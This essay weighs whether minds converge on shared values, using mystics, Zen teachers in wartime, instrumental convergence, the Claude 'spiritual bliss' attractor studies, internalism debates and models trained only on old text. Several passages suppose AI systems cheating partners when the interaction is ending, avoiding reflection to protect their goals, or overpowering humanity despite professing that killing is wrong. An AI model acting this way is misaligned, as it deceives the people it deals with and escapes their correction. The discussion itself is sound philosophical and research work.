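Witnesses can agree and all be wrong even if none of them copied, the questions were neutral and nobody discounted the dissenters. People everywhere see the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, although it takes up about the same width of sky in both places. They agree because everyone's vision works in much the same way. A shared cause like this makes agreement likely even when there is nothing to discover, so it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

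### Similar brains in similar conditions

Mystics from unconnected traditions often use similar practices, such as fasting, going without sleep, slowing their breathing, repeating a phrase for hours or sitting in silence. Some also take drugs. Human brains are much alike, so the same practices might produce the same state in a Carmelite nun and a Zen monk who know nothing of each other's religion.

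Drugs provide the clearest evidence. Psilocybin acts mainly on one type of serotonin receptor. In 1998 the psychiatrist Franz Vollenweider and his colleagues found that psilocybin had little psychological effect on volunteers who were also given a drug that blocks this receptor. The evidence on meditation is weaker. In the early 2000s the neuroscientist Andrew Newberg and his colleagues scanned eight Tibetan Buddhist meditators and three Franciscan nuns. In both groups, increased frontal activity tended to go with decreased activity in part of the parietal lobe, which helps people keep track of where their bodies are. Newberg suggested that when this region is less active, the boundary between self and world seems to disappear. A study of eleven people can't establish that, but it is the right kind of explanation for the little that mystics seem to share. It predicts similar feelings of lost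 boundaries and no particular agreement about God, which is roughly what mystics report.

In *Religion and Science* (1935), Bertrand Russell wrote that science has no grounds for treating "the man who eats little and sees heaven" differently from a heavy drinker who sees snakes. He argued that both have abnormal perceptions because they have put their bodies into an abnormal condition. He thought ordinary perception deserved more trust because it has to fit the facts fairly well for us to survive, whereas survival does not require a starving man's visions to be accurate.

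Broad answered this sort of objection. If people miss an aspect of reality in daily life, they would probably have to be in an unusual state to notice it. A person might need to be slightly "cracked", he wrote, to have peep-holes into a world beyond the senses. So we should expect mystics to be physically or mentally unusual even if they are right.

I think Broad is right that a mystic's abnormal condition is not much evidence against the mystic, since we would expect it whether or not the experience is accurate. But his answer would also help the drinker, who could say that only drunk people can see the snakes. The drinker's real problem is that other people can check, as Broad pointed out about rats. Nobody can check an undifferentiated unity, so the mystic's claim can be neither refuted nor confirmed this way.

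A more general reply is that a brain mechanism alone doesn't show an experience to be false. When someone looks at an apple, a scanner will find activity in the visual cortex, but the apple is still real. James argued similarly in the *Varieties* that if bodily causes discredited religious beliefs, they would discredit scientific ones too.

This is correct, but the apple also helps cause the activity in the visual cortex. If we took it away, the experience would normally stop. The question about mystics is whether the same fasting and the same brain would produce the same experience with no God or ultimate unity there. If they would, the experience might still be accurate, but having it is no reason to think so. A believer can say that God designed the brain so that prayer and fasting would reveal him. That may be true, but a brain that evolved without any such purpose could produce the same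 reports, so they don't favour either explanation.

### Agreement that pays

Minds can also agree about values for reasons that don't depend on those values being correct. Minds that have nothing in common except a need for electricity will all oppose power cuts. This is instrumental convergence, in which minds with different goals value the same means. It is fairly easy to recognise when the means is something like electricity, but harder when the means looks like a virtue.

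Suppose a paperclip-maker and a stamp-maker trade with each other repeatedly. An honest trade gives each of them 3 units of whatever it wants. Cheating an honest partner gives the cheat 5 and the partner nothing, and if both cheat they get 1 each. Suppose also that neither will ever trade honestly again after being cheated, and that after each trade there is a probability *p* of another one. The average total for an agent that stays honest, and for one that starts by cheating, is then

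$$\text{honest: } \frac{3}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{cheat: } 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Honesty yields more than cheating whenever *p* is above one half. At 0.9 it yields 30 units, compared with 14 for cheating, and at 0.2 it yields 3.75, compared with 5.25. The two very different minds would therefore both keep their promises at 0.9, and both would start cheating if they expected the trade to end soon. An observer who watched them at 0.9 might well conclude that both had discovered the value of honesty.

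Humans are different, since many of us tip in restaurants we will never visit again. Cooperation probably helped our ancestors for reasons like the ones in this example, and evolution gave us feelings that make us care about fairness for its own sake. So a value can begin as a useful means and become a final value. A careful observer who checked how people behave when cheating would benefit them would then find real moral agreement, even though that agreement came from the benefits of cooperating.

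Pressure to conform can produce the same agreement much faster. Forethought gives the example of polygamy among Mormons, whose church endorsed it for much of the nineteenth century. The US government pressed the church to stop, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that it should do so. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely. A survey today would find that they agree with other Americans, but their answers wouldn't show that the agreement began with government pressure.

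### Why moral views have become more alike

Michael Smith argued from history that people converge because they are discovering moral truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a good deal of convergence has happened. In the World Values Survey, societies tend to move towards secular and self-expressive values as they industrialise and then shift to knowledge-based work. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. But we judge this history by modern values, and it is trivially true that values have moved towards the ones we have now.

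Forethought offers three explanations for the agreement that don't involve people discovering the truth. One is that liberal values spread in a single wave, and other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. If so, nothing in particular holds the present agreement in place, and a new power or ideology could shift values in another direction.

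Another explanation is that industrial and post-industrial economies favour liberal and egalitarian views, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. If so, we should expect different countries to keep arriving at similar values as long as they have similar economies, but we would have no such reason to expect this in a world where AI does the work. A government that no longer needs educated, willing workers has one less reason to treat them well, and values could drift or reverse.

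The remaining explanation is that globalisation rewards conformity, because countries with similar morals find it easier to trade and avoid war. If so, the agreement should last as long as countries need each other. A country whose AI systems made it self-sufficient and militarily secure would have less reason to conform. How fast its views changed would depend on how many people had, like the Mormons, come to believe what they once only professed.

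If people have instead been discovering moral truths, the agreement should survive all these changes, at least among people who keep thinking about the arguments. So the explanations make different predictions about the future, but they all fit the past two hundred years fairly well.

The pattern of who has benefited from moral progress is some evidence that pressure explains it better than insight. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, now accounts for much of this. If moral progress depends on victims who can exert pressure, it will also leave out digital minds designed never to complain. On the other hand, many British abolitionists campaigned for enslaved people across an ocean who had little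 power over them, and people now campaign for chickens. Arguments seem to have contributed to moral progress, though we don't know how much.

### Evolutionary debunking

Nearly every culture holds that parents should look after their children. An obvious explanation is that parents who did so were more likely to have descendants, including us. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They might all agree on this duty and feel as certain of it as we do of our duty to our children.

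The philosopher Sharon Street argues against moral realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She says that evolution has strongly influenced what we value, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards the right values. If they are related, realists have to claim that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But it is simpler to say that our ancestors came to value caring for children, for example, because it leaves more surviving children, whether or not it is also right.

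This applies Russell's point about perception to ethics. An ancestor who misjudged where a cliff was would fall off it, so selection favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs. Being wrong about morality would not in itself have carried such a penalty.

David Enoch, a realist, replies that our values may match moral truths without luck or moral perception. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushes creatures towards valuing whatever helps them survive, so it also pushes them towards something good. Street's side objects that this assumes a moral truth in order to show that we can know moral truths. Realists answer that we can't defend the reliability of our senses without assuming something about the physical world either, which seems fair.

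But even if Enoch's reply saves moral knowledge, it does little to support the argument from agreement. Evolved creatures would value survival whether or not it is good, so agreement among a thousand species would add no evidence for Enoch's starting assumption that survival is good.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why we favour our families but doesn't easily explain why some people conclude that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They think people reached that view by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it was generally useful and that also lets us do mathematics our ancestors never needed. If so, agreement about impartiality would be better evidence for convergence than agreement about caring for our children. But far fewer people agree about impartiality, and a cynic could say that preaching it brings social rewards.

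Current AI systems did not evolve, but they learned from text written by humans and can pick up our evolved values from it. Their agreement with us may therefore not be independent evidence that advanced minds converge on the same values.

### When two copies of Claude talk to each other

We can compare such explanations in some detail in the case of Claude Opus 4, whose system card (a report on a new model's behaviour) Anthropic published in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them hardly any instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed elaborate gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and blank messages.

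Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of transcripts, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and wrote that it had not trained Claude for this. Claude also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety audits, where it had been given a task, sometimes a harmful one. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

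Much of this resembles Stace's list, including the unity, the joy and the insistence that words are inadequate. Someone who already believes in a common core might therefore see Claude's output as new evidence for it. There are at least four explanations to compare.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, argues that repetition amplified a small bias. He compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce the same picture hundreds of times. Each copy differs slightly from the last, and if the differences lean in one direction, the final picture can be a grotesque exaggeration. Experiments in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, which passed text from one model to the next, also support the idea that a bias too small to notice in one output can grow over many. As with compound interest, a tendency that grows by 5% with each message is about nineteen times as strong after sixty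 messages.

Amplification explains why the conversations become extreme, but it doesn't explain why they become spiritual. Alexander attributes that to the character Anthropic gave Claude in training. He supposes that the company aimed for someone friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the model filled in the rest as "kind of a hippie". Hippies talk about consciousness and bliss more than most people do, so two of them with no other topic will eventually discuss those subjects.

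A third explanation is that the training data contains a great deal of spiritual writing, including conversations in which characters reach enlightenment. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) set out to analyse the language, imagery and cultural roots of chatbots' spiritual talk, but noted that companies don't publish the data behind commercial models. The training data must be part of the explanation, because Claude learned Sanskrit from it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the web contains an enormous amount of Christian writing, yet Claude almost never mentioned supernatural beings and drew mostly on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. This seems closer to one fairly modern, godless kind of spirituality than to an average of the world's religious texts, and it suits the character Alexander describes.

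The last explanation is that the copies of Claude discovered something about consciousness or reality. The explanations can be combined, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | Other companies' models | Later versions of Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small bias, amplified | Extreme end states, but of different kinds | A new end state whenever the bias changes |
| Trained character | Bliss if the character is similar | Changes with the character |
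| Spiritual text | Bliss within reach of any model trained on the web | Bliss remains within reach |
| Discovery | Bliss, especially in the most capable models | Bliss continues or becomes more common |

### What the researchers who ran it think

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the two Anthropic researchers who had run into the behaviour in their experiments, say that bliss was the default outcome for Opus 4. Bowman had tried to steer conversations towards the dark prophecies that other people had obtained from pairs of chatbots, and got almost none. He thinks Alexander's account is about right. Fish is less sure, because he would not have guessed that this one tendency would beat all the others.

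Clara Collier, who interviewed Bowman and Fish, raised a good objection to simple amplification. If each copy exaggerates what the other just wrote, the conversation should become more and more frantic, but it calms down, sometimes to a single candle emoji. Bowman and Fish agree that the conversations go through distinct phases. On a naive reading, a bias towards discussing consciousness should only have produced deeper discussions of consciousness.

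The agreement may be partly due to the models having no way to leave. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other, and usually without any bliss. Bowman describes the conversations as reaching a natural stopping point, then gratitude, then bliss. The later phases may therefore be what a very polite model writes when it has said goodbye but still has to produce another twenty messages. This would help explain the silence, but not why the farewells turned mystical.

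### Other models and later versions

Other models also drift, but often to different places. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between pairs of models, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 designed systems and procedures. Asked to talk about climbing, it ended up repeating a line about how grades vary between gyms. When the prompt forbade frameworks and decision trees, it still produced a branching decision system by turn 22. A commenter on the post tried GPT-4o and got page after page of advice on engaging stakeholders, which nobody takes as evidence about the ultimate nature of reality.

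The same discussion includes a warning against inferring a preference from an end state. Someone can eat a whole bowl of crisps, one at a time, and feel worse for it. They take each crisp out of habit, without ever having wanted the result.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and represented each message's meaning numerically, as the *Artificial Hivemind* study did. Messages from copies of the same model began in roughly the same region as other models' messages, then moved to a region of their own. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final messages. This ratio was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.5 for Nemotron to 4.1 for Gemini Flash, so each model's final messages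 were more similar to each other than to any other model's. The models also ended in separate regions when they had no debating roles. Because the topics were assigned, these conversations had less room to turn mystical than Anthropic's did, and the measure may pick up style as much as content. Still, we would expect separate endings if conversations amplify each model's biases, but not if the models are discovering the same truth.

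Anthropic's later results are the most direct test. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of a series of Claude models. Bliss was the end state in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end, which supports the idea that being unable to leave affects how conversations end. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but under 5% of Mythos Preview's.

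If the models were discovering a truth, we would expect the opposite, because these later models are much more capable. This fits a change in the trained character, though Anthropic doesn't identify the cause. Bowman had also warned earlier that Claude models differ in too many ways for controlled comparisons. Anthropic's September 2026 card for its newer Mythos 5.1 has no section on such conversations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), that model's most frequent concern is whether its reports about itself are valid, since it may answer positively only because of its training.

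*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reports a replication using 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached bliss within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So bliss also occurs in models other than Claude, and, at least in this setup, it still occurred in Claude's 4.5 generation.

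The two results for Sonnet 4.5 may conflict less than they seem to. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models that they were AI agents who could follow any direction "that calls to you", which is slightly spiritual wording. They also defined bliss more broadly. An AI judge sorted each conversation into one of six phases, and they counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Anthropic looked for capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and celebratory emoji. A quiet exchange of symbols could therefore count as bliss for Lopez-Sola and colleagues but as an emoji collapse for Anthropic, although Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried to screen out conversations that were merely winding down.

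They suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than the characteristics of a particular model, but their data seem to me to point the other way. From the twentieth turn on, which model was talking accounted for 72% of the variation along the dimension that best separated bliss from the other endings. If dialogue alone produced bliss, Grok and Haiku should have reached it too.

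Models from four companies reached the bliss state, which is evidence against an explanation that involves only Claude's character. But the other companies also train their models to be warm and agreeable, and some models learn from others' output. People also wrote a great deal about the bliss state after May 2025, and models trained since then may have learned from those accounts. Bowman thinks that descriptions of how language models behave increasingly influence how they behave. The later models are therefore weak independent evidence even that the bliss state isn't specific to Claude's character.

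The best evidence for something deeper probably comes from a different experiment. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing. The models then described subjective experiences, and these descriptions were more alike across model families than descriptions of any comparison state. The effects were stronger in newer and larger models, as we would expect if the models were discovering something true. However, the models had been instructed to look inward, and they all learned much the same vocabulary from the web for describing what people find when they do. A larger model might just follow the instruction better.

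The most plausible explanation combines three causes. Training gave some models a slight leaning towards warm, reflective talk, spiritual writing provided the vocabulary, and long conversations that they couldn't end amplified that leaning. This leaves open whether the models feel anything. Alexander points out that hippies may take up meditation only because they are hippies, and still experience bliss when they meditate.

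Someone who believes in the discovery can reply that Anthropic trained the insight out of its later models, perhaps by accident. Nothing published rules this out. But if ordinary changes to a chatbot's training can remove the insight, ordinary training could also have produced it.

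## Does shared insight lead to shared values?

Even if mystics of different traditions did find the same truth, or advanced minds will, they might still want different things. Two people who learn that they have a year to live may spend it very differently.

### From unity to compassion

Stace thought that the experience of unity leads to compassion. He said that mystics trace selfishness and cruelty to people's sense of being separate from one another. In a mystical experience this separateness disappears, and love naturally accompanies the change. He quotes the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote that "the inflicter of suffering and the sufferer are one".

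In its full form, the theory makes mystical experience the only source of love. But many kind people have never had one. Stace answers that they must have a latent mystical sense that affects them without their knowing it, and he says the same of animals that care for their young. He admits that this is hard to believe and that he can't rule out other sources of love. He is confident only that love is part of the mystical consciousness, since mystics report that it is, and that this love should give them a strong motive to help others.

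Even the smaller claim is doubtful. Stace's list of features that mystical experiences share does not include love. The closest item is joy, peace or blessedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Upanishads and early Advaita texts do not describe Brahman as loving or compassionate. The Upanishads also provide some of Stace's best evidence for a shared experience.

The American philosopher Arthur Danto thought the unity of all things would undermine morality. He held that moral rules apply only if the factual beliefs behind them are true. A rule against stealing, for example, makes sense only if people can own things. Similarly, if all is one, there are no other people to treat well or badly.

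One reply is that people can care about others' welfare without believing that others are ultimately separate beings. A doctor who follows Advaita Vedanta may think that she and her patient are one, but she can still see which of them has the broken leg. This seems to answer Danto, but it doesn't show that a belief in unity would make the doctor kind. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the god Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight his own relatives, partly on the grounds that nobody can kill the true self. Gandhi read the battle as an allegory and treated the same book as a guide to nonviolence. *Morality and Mysticism* (1976) examines Stace's and Danto's arguments and suggests that mystical consciousness and morality have no important logical connection in either direction.

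The philosopher Richard Jones attributes mystics' morals to their upbringing and training. He thinks a mystical experience can remove someone's self-centredness without making them care about others, and that how they then act depends on their tradition's teachings. Bernard of Clairvaux, for example, wrote about the love between the soul and God and also preached a crusade.

In *Philosophy of Mysticism*, a 2016 review of Jones's book in Reading Religion, Jerome Gellman objects that some mystical experiences contradict what the mystic expected, and some lead people to change religion. Experiences can apparently change beliefs as well as reinforce them, and if they can change beliefs about God, they may also be able to change beliefs about right and wrong. This is a fair objection to Jones's strongest claims. But converts usually adopt the ethics of their new religion, so a conversion doesn't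 show that the ethics came from the experience. Better evidence would be a mystic who came away from an experience with a moral view that nobody around them held.

Stace's own comparison of the Buddha and Gandhi gives Jones some support. Stace thought both men drew their compassion from the same spiritual source. But the Buddha believed suffering is unavoidable for anyone who remains a separate self, so he spent his life teaching people how to escape that condition. Gandhi believed political action could also reduce suffering, so he organised campaigns. If Stace is right, the same insight and compassion led to very different lives because the two men disagreed about what would help.

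### Zen teachers and the war

Stace declined to say whether mysticism has made people better in practice. He thought history is too complicated to settle the question, and that we shouldn't judge an ideal by its abuses. However, the record of Japanese Zen teachers in the Second World War allows a narrower test, because Western students had accepted some of these teachers as enlightened before learning what they had said during the war.

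The Zen master Harada Daiun Sogaku and his student and successor, Yasutani Haku'un, both supported Japanese militarism. Philip Kapleau, who wrote a bestselling introduction to Zen, praised Harada's "profound spiritual insight". In 1939 Harada had written that marching and shooting on command were "the manifestation of the highest wisdom of enlightenment" (Baran, 1998, *Zen Holy War?*). *An Ethical Critique of Wartime Zen* (Victoria, 2015) quotes Yasutani as writing that anyone who understood the Buddhist precepts would know that one should kill "as many as possible", and adds that he used Buddhist teaching to justify his anti-Semitism. Brian Victoria, himself a Zen priest, writes in *Zen as a Cult of Death* (2013) that many other leading Zen masters and scholars also supported Japanese militarism.

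*Zen Masters on the Battlefield (Part II)* says that Nakajima Genjō, a Zen priest who served in the Japanese military, had his first enlightenment experience the year before he enlisted, though he was not yet a recognised master. His case therefore doesn't fit the possible defence that these men became enlightened only later.

Some of the evidence is in dispute. *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War* (2015) checks the Japanese originals and argues that Victoria quotes Suzuki selectively. The case against Yasutani is firmer because Kubota Ji'un, who studied under him for 25 years and later led the organisation he founded, confirmed that Yasutani had promoted right-wing and anti-Semitic views during and after the war. In *Book review*, the blogger ahorbinski (2014) quotes Victoria as saying he chose this period because it was not representative of Zen's relationship with war, so we can't use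 it to estimate how often enlightened people support wars.

It also doesn't show that Zen made these teachers militarists, since many other Japanese people supported the war too. But Jones would expect mystics to share the politics of the people around them. The Chinese monk Taixu, a leading Buddhist reformer, toured Asia in 1939 and 1940 to win support for China's resistance to Japan's invasion.

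Victoria collects several explanations that Buddhists have offered. David Brazier, a British-born Buddhist priest, argued that Yasutani can't have been enlightened: "My definition of enlightenment does not have room for anti-Semitism." A 1990 article in the magazine New Realities defined enlightenment similarly, saying that mystical experiences can leave a person's habits unchanged, whereas enlightenment is "an irreducibly moral notion".

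People can define enlightenment to include compassion, but then "enlightened people are compassionate" is true by definition and tells us nothing about what insight does to people. We would again be choosing our evidence by whether it agrees with the claim. To avoid this circularity, we would need to identify enlightened people without looking at their morals.

Zen already has a procedure for checking insight, in which a master examines a student and certifies the student's insight. Harada and Yasutani were both masters of this kind. Victoria points out that if such masters were not enlightened, their students' enlightenment is in doubt too. So if Brazier's answer is right, Zen's examiners can't reliably tell who has had the insight, and we should trust them less when they say that their students have all discovered the same thing.

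In the other three explanations, the insight was real. Bodhin Kjolhede, who leads the Zen centre that Kapleau founded, suggested that enlightenment has many levels and that prejudices can survive most of them. Kono Taitsū, a senior figure in the Rinzai school of Zen, said that staying enlightened twenty-four hours a day is very hard, and that the wartime masters lapsed and lacked courage. Kubota separated Yasutani's politics from his Buddhist teaching. Different explanations could be true of different teachers, although Victoria calls them mutually exclusive. If any of these three is right, someone can have a genuine insight and still promote mass killing.

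### Knowing the good and wanting it

Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral knowledge. According to the strong form of motivational internalism, an AI that sincerely judges that it ought not to deceive people must have some motive to be honest, though other motives can outweigh it. Many internalists hold the weaker view that such a judgment guarantees a motive only in someone who is psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and an AI might be neither. Externalists think the motive has to come from something else, such as a desire to do what is right, and that the AI could lack this desire.

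Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey suggests that we shouldn't take the combination for granted, although the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

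In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if moral truths don't depend on what we want, as moral realism holds, the correct morality may strike most people as strange or even alien. If externalism about motivation is true, people could learn this morality and not care. If internalism is true, learning it would change what they want, so they might prefer not to learn it. They suggest this reluctance may be why people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity.

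It also gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after many years of careful thought, you would no longer see any justification for putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway, because they don't regard the person they might become after that reflection as an authority on what to do now.

The argument is convincing for externalism, but weaker for internalism. To avoid a moral truth, a mind has to suspect roughly what it would find, and it might come across the truth while working on something else. But an AI that protects its goals, as Dung expects, would have a reason to avoid any line of thought likely to change them. It could still study human morality well enough to predict what people will do, as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without feeling bound by it.

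Häggström lists what would have to be true for moral facts to stop a superintelligent paperclip-maker. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but allows that it may hold. The last part is stronger than ordinary internalism, because a faint motive that the AI could override would not stop it.

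Even if the Tall Order holds, humans might not like the result. If the true morality requires only maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom once suggested that people who can still choose the AI's values could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and devoting nearly everything else to maximising pleasure.

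Dung thinks that the argument from realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of internalism, even in its strong form. His example is a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when calling an act wrong, perhaps because the professor is only reporting what other people call wrong.

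Even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism can't prevent this, just as the necessary truth that all bachelors are unmarried can't prevent a bachelor from getting married. After the wedding, we would stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, strong internalism implies only that the superintelligence never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting". Brazier's answer about Yasutani has the same weakness.

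An internalist could reply that a mind incapable of real moral judgements lacks an important kind of knowledge, and so does not surpass humans in every way. That may be correct, but it offers little protection against a dangerous AI. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity even if it were better than us only at strategically important tasks.

### Four steps from insight to conduct

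The argument that shared insight will make minds behave alike holds only if the minds have the same insight, draw the same moral belief from it, gain the same motive from that belief, and act on that motive in the same way. Danto and Stace disagreed about which moral belief follows from unity. Externalists doubt that the motive must follow from the belief. In Stace's account, the Buddha and Gandhi had the same motive but acted differently.

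Under internalism, a belief counts as moral only when it motivates, so minds that share a moral belief will share at least some motive. But this makes it harder to be sure that they share the belief, because a mind could write excellent ethics essays without being motivated by what they say.

The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table uses the same invented probability for every step. Its last column also treats the first step, the shared insight itself, as uncertain.

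| Probability of each step | Same motive, given the same insight | Same conduct, given the same insight | Same conduct, if the insight is also uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely may feel fairly confident about the whole argument, but should give it only a 41% chance. The convergence claim is about values, so it requires only the steps up to and including the shared motive, but anyone who relies on convergence for safety also needs the last step.

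Calculations like this can also make an argument look worse than it is. People tend to judge each step separately and forget that success at one step can make the next more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that developers have built minds that care about getting ethics right. If they have, each of the three steps after the insight has a 95% chance of holding, and if they haven't, each has a 45% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 70% chance, and multiplying the three gives 34%. But the correct answer is 47%, because if the first step holds, the minds are more likely to be the kind that care, which makes the later steps more likely to hold too.

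Minds could also act alike without any shared insight. For example, they might all keep their promises because they want to trade.

In the example with two kinds of mind, the probability of shared conduct is about 0.86 if the minds cared about ethics from the start and 0.09 if they didn't. That is a problem for the convergence claim, which says that minds will end up with the same values even from widely different starting points.

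## Tests that could separate real convergence from shared framing

Researchers can run experiments on AIs that they can't run on mystics. Nobody can raise Teresa of Ávila again in a Zen monastery and see whether she still reports union with God, but researchers can do almost that with an AI. They can choose what a model reads, train it again with one thing changed, and put the same question to many copies that have no memory of each other's answers. This is also cheap for small models. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three models on old Polish text for about $104.

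Researchers can even choose a model's values. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), they instilled compassion for animals partway through training, then trained some copies to be helpful and others to write code. The helpfulness training did more damage than the coding training to both the models' compassion and their moral reasoning in English. The last stage of training can therefore weaken values instilled earlier, so a test of convergence has to control both stages.

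An AI can also write out its arguments at any length, whereas Stace had to infer Teresa's experiences from her confessor's books. But the argument a model writes may not be what produced its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justify their choices with lofty principles but choose actions that fit a much less developed kind of moral reasoning. Unlike people, the models also reasoned in nearly the same way about every dilemma.

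Researchers can study mystics, but the superintelligences in the convergence claim don't exist yet. Researchers therefore have to test weaker models and see whether their values become more alike as the models improve. Even a clear trend might stop or reverse before models become superintelligent.

### Models trained only on old text

Nearly all current models were trained on the modern web, and asking one to write like someone from 1905 doesn't remove its modern knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 as examples, and concluded that neither prompting nor further training eliminates anachronism. The same problem affects *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project with 18 models covering nine centuries, because its models are modern Llama models that were further trained on old text.

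A few groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained the largest, talkie, on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM mostly on books from Harvard's library. Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) trained a model on old texts in Classical Chinese, and Kocur trained one on old texts in Polish. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

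| Model | Training text | Parameters in the largest version | Later material that its makers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | English, before 1931 | 13 billion | Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | Probably four later books, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor |
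| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 349 million | 0.04% to 0.38% of the text |

talkie also has a modern twin, a model with the same architecture that used the same amount of computation but learned from the web. talkie-lm, the project's download page, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. This is the closest thing anyone has to raising the same mind in two different centuries.

### How later ideas get in

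The language model talkie is meant to know nothing after 1930, but when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later text can slip in when, for example, a library lists a book under 1925 but its copy is a 1960 edition with a new preface. Yet talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." So a model can absorb something from later text even if it doesn't show up in the answer to a direct question.

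A more serious leak came from talkie's training as a chatbot. Levine and colleagues started with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and trained talkie towards the higher-scoring answers. The average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this training. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version of talkie answered in lists after this process, much as modern chatbots do. If the chatbot version of talkie agreed with Claude about ethics, nobody could treat their answers as independent evidence. Levine and colleagues hope to use old-text models as the judges in future.

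Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in TypewriterLM's chatbot training to use only words from a particular old document, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, and modern models helped choose which examples to keep.

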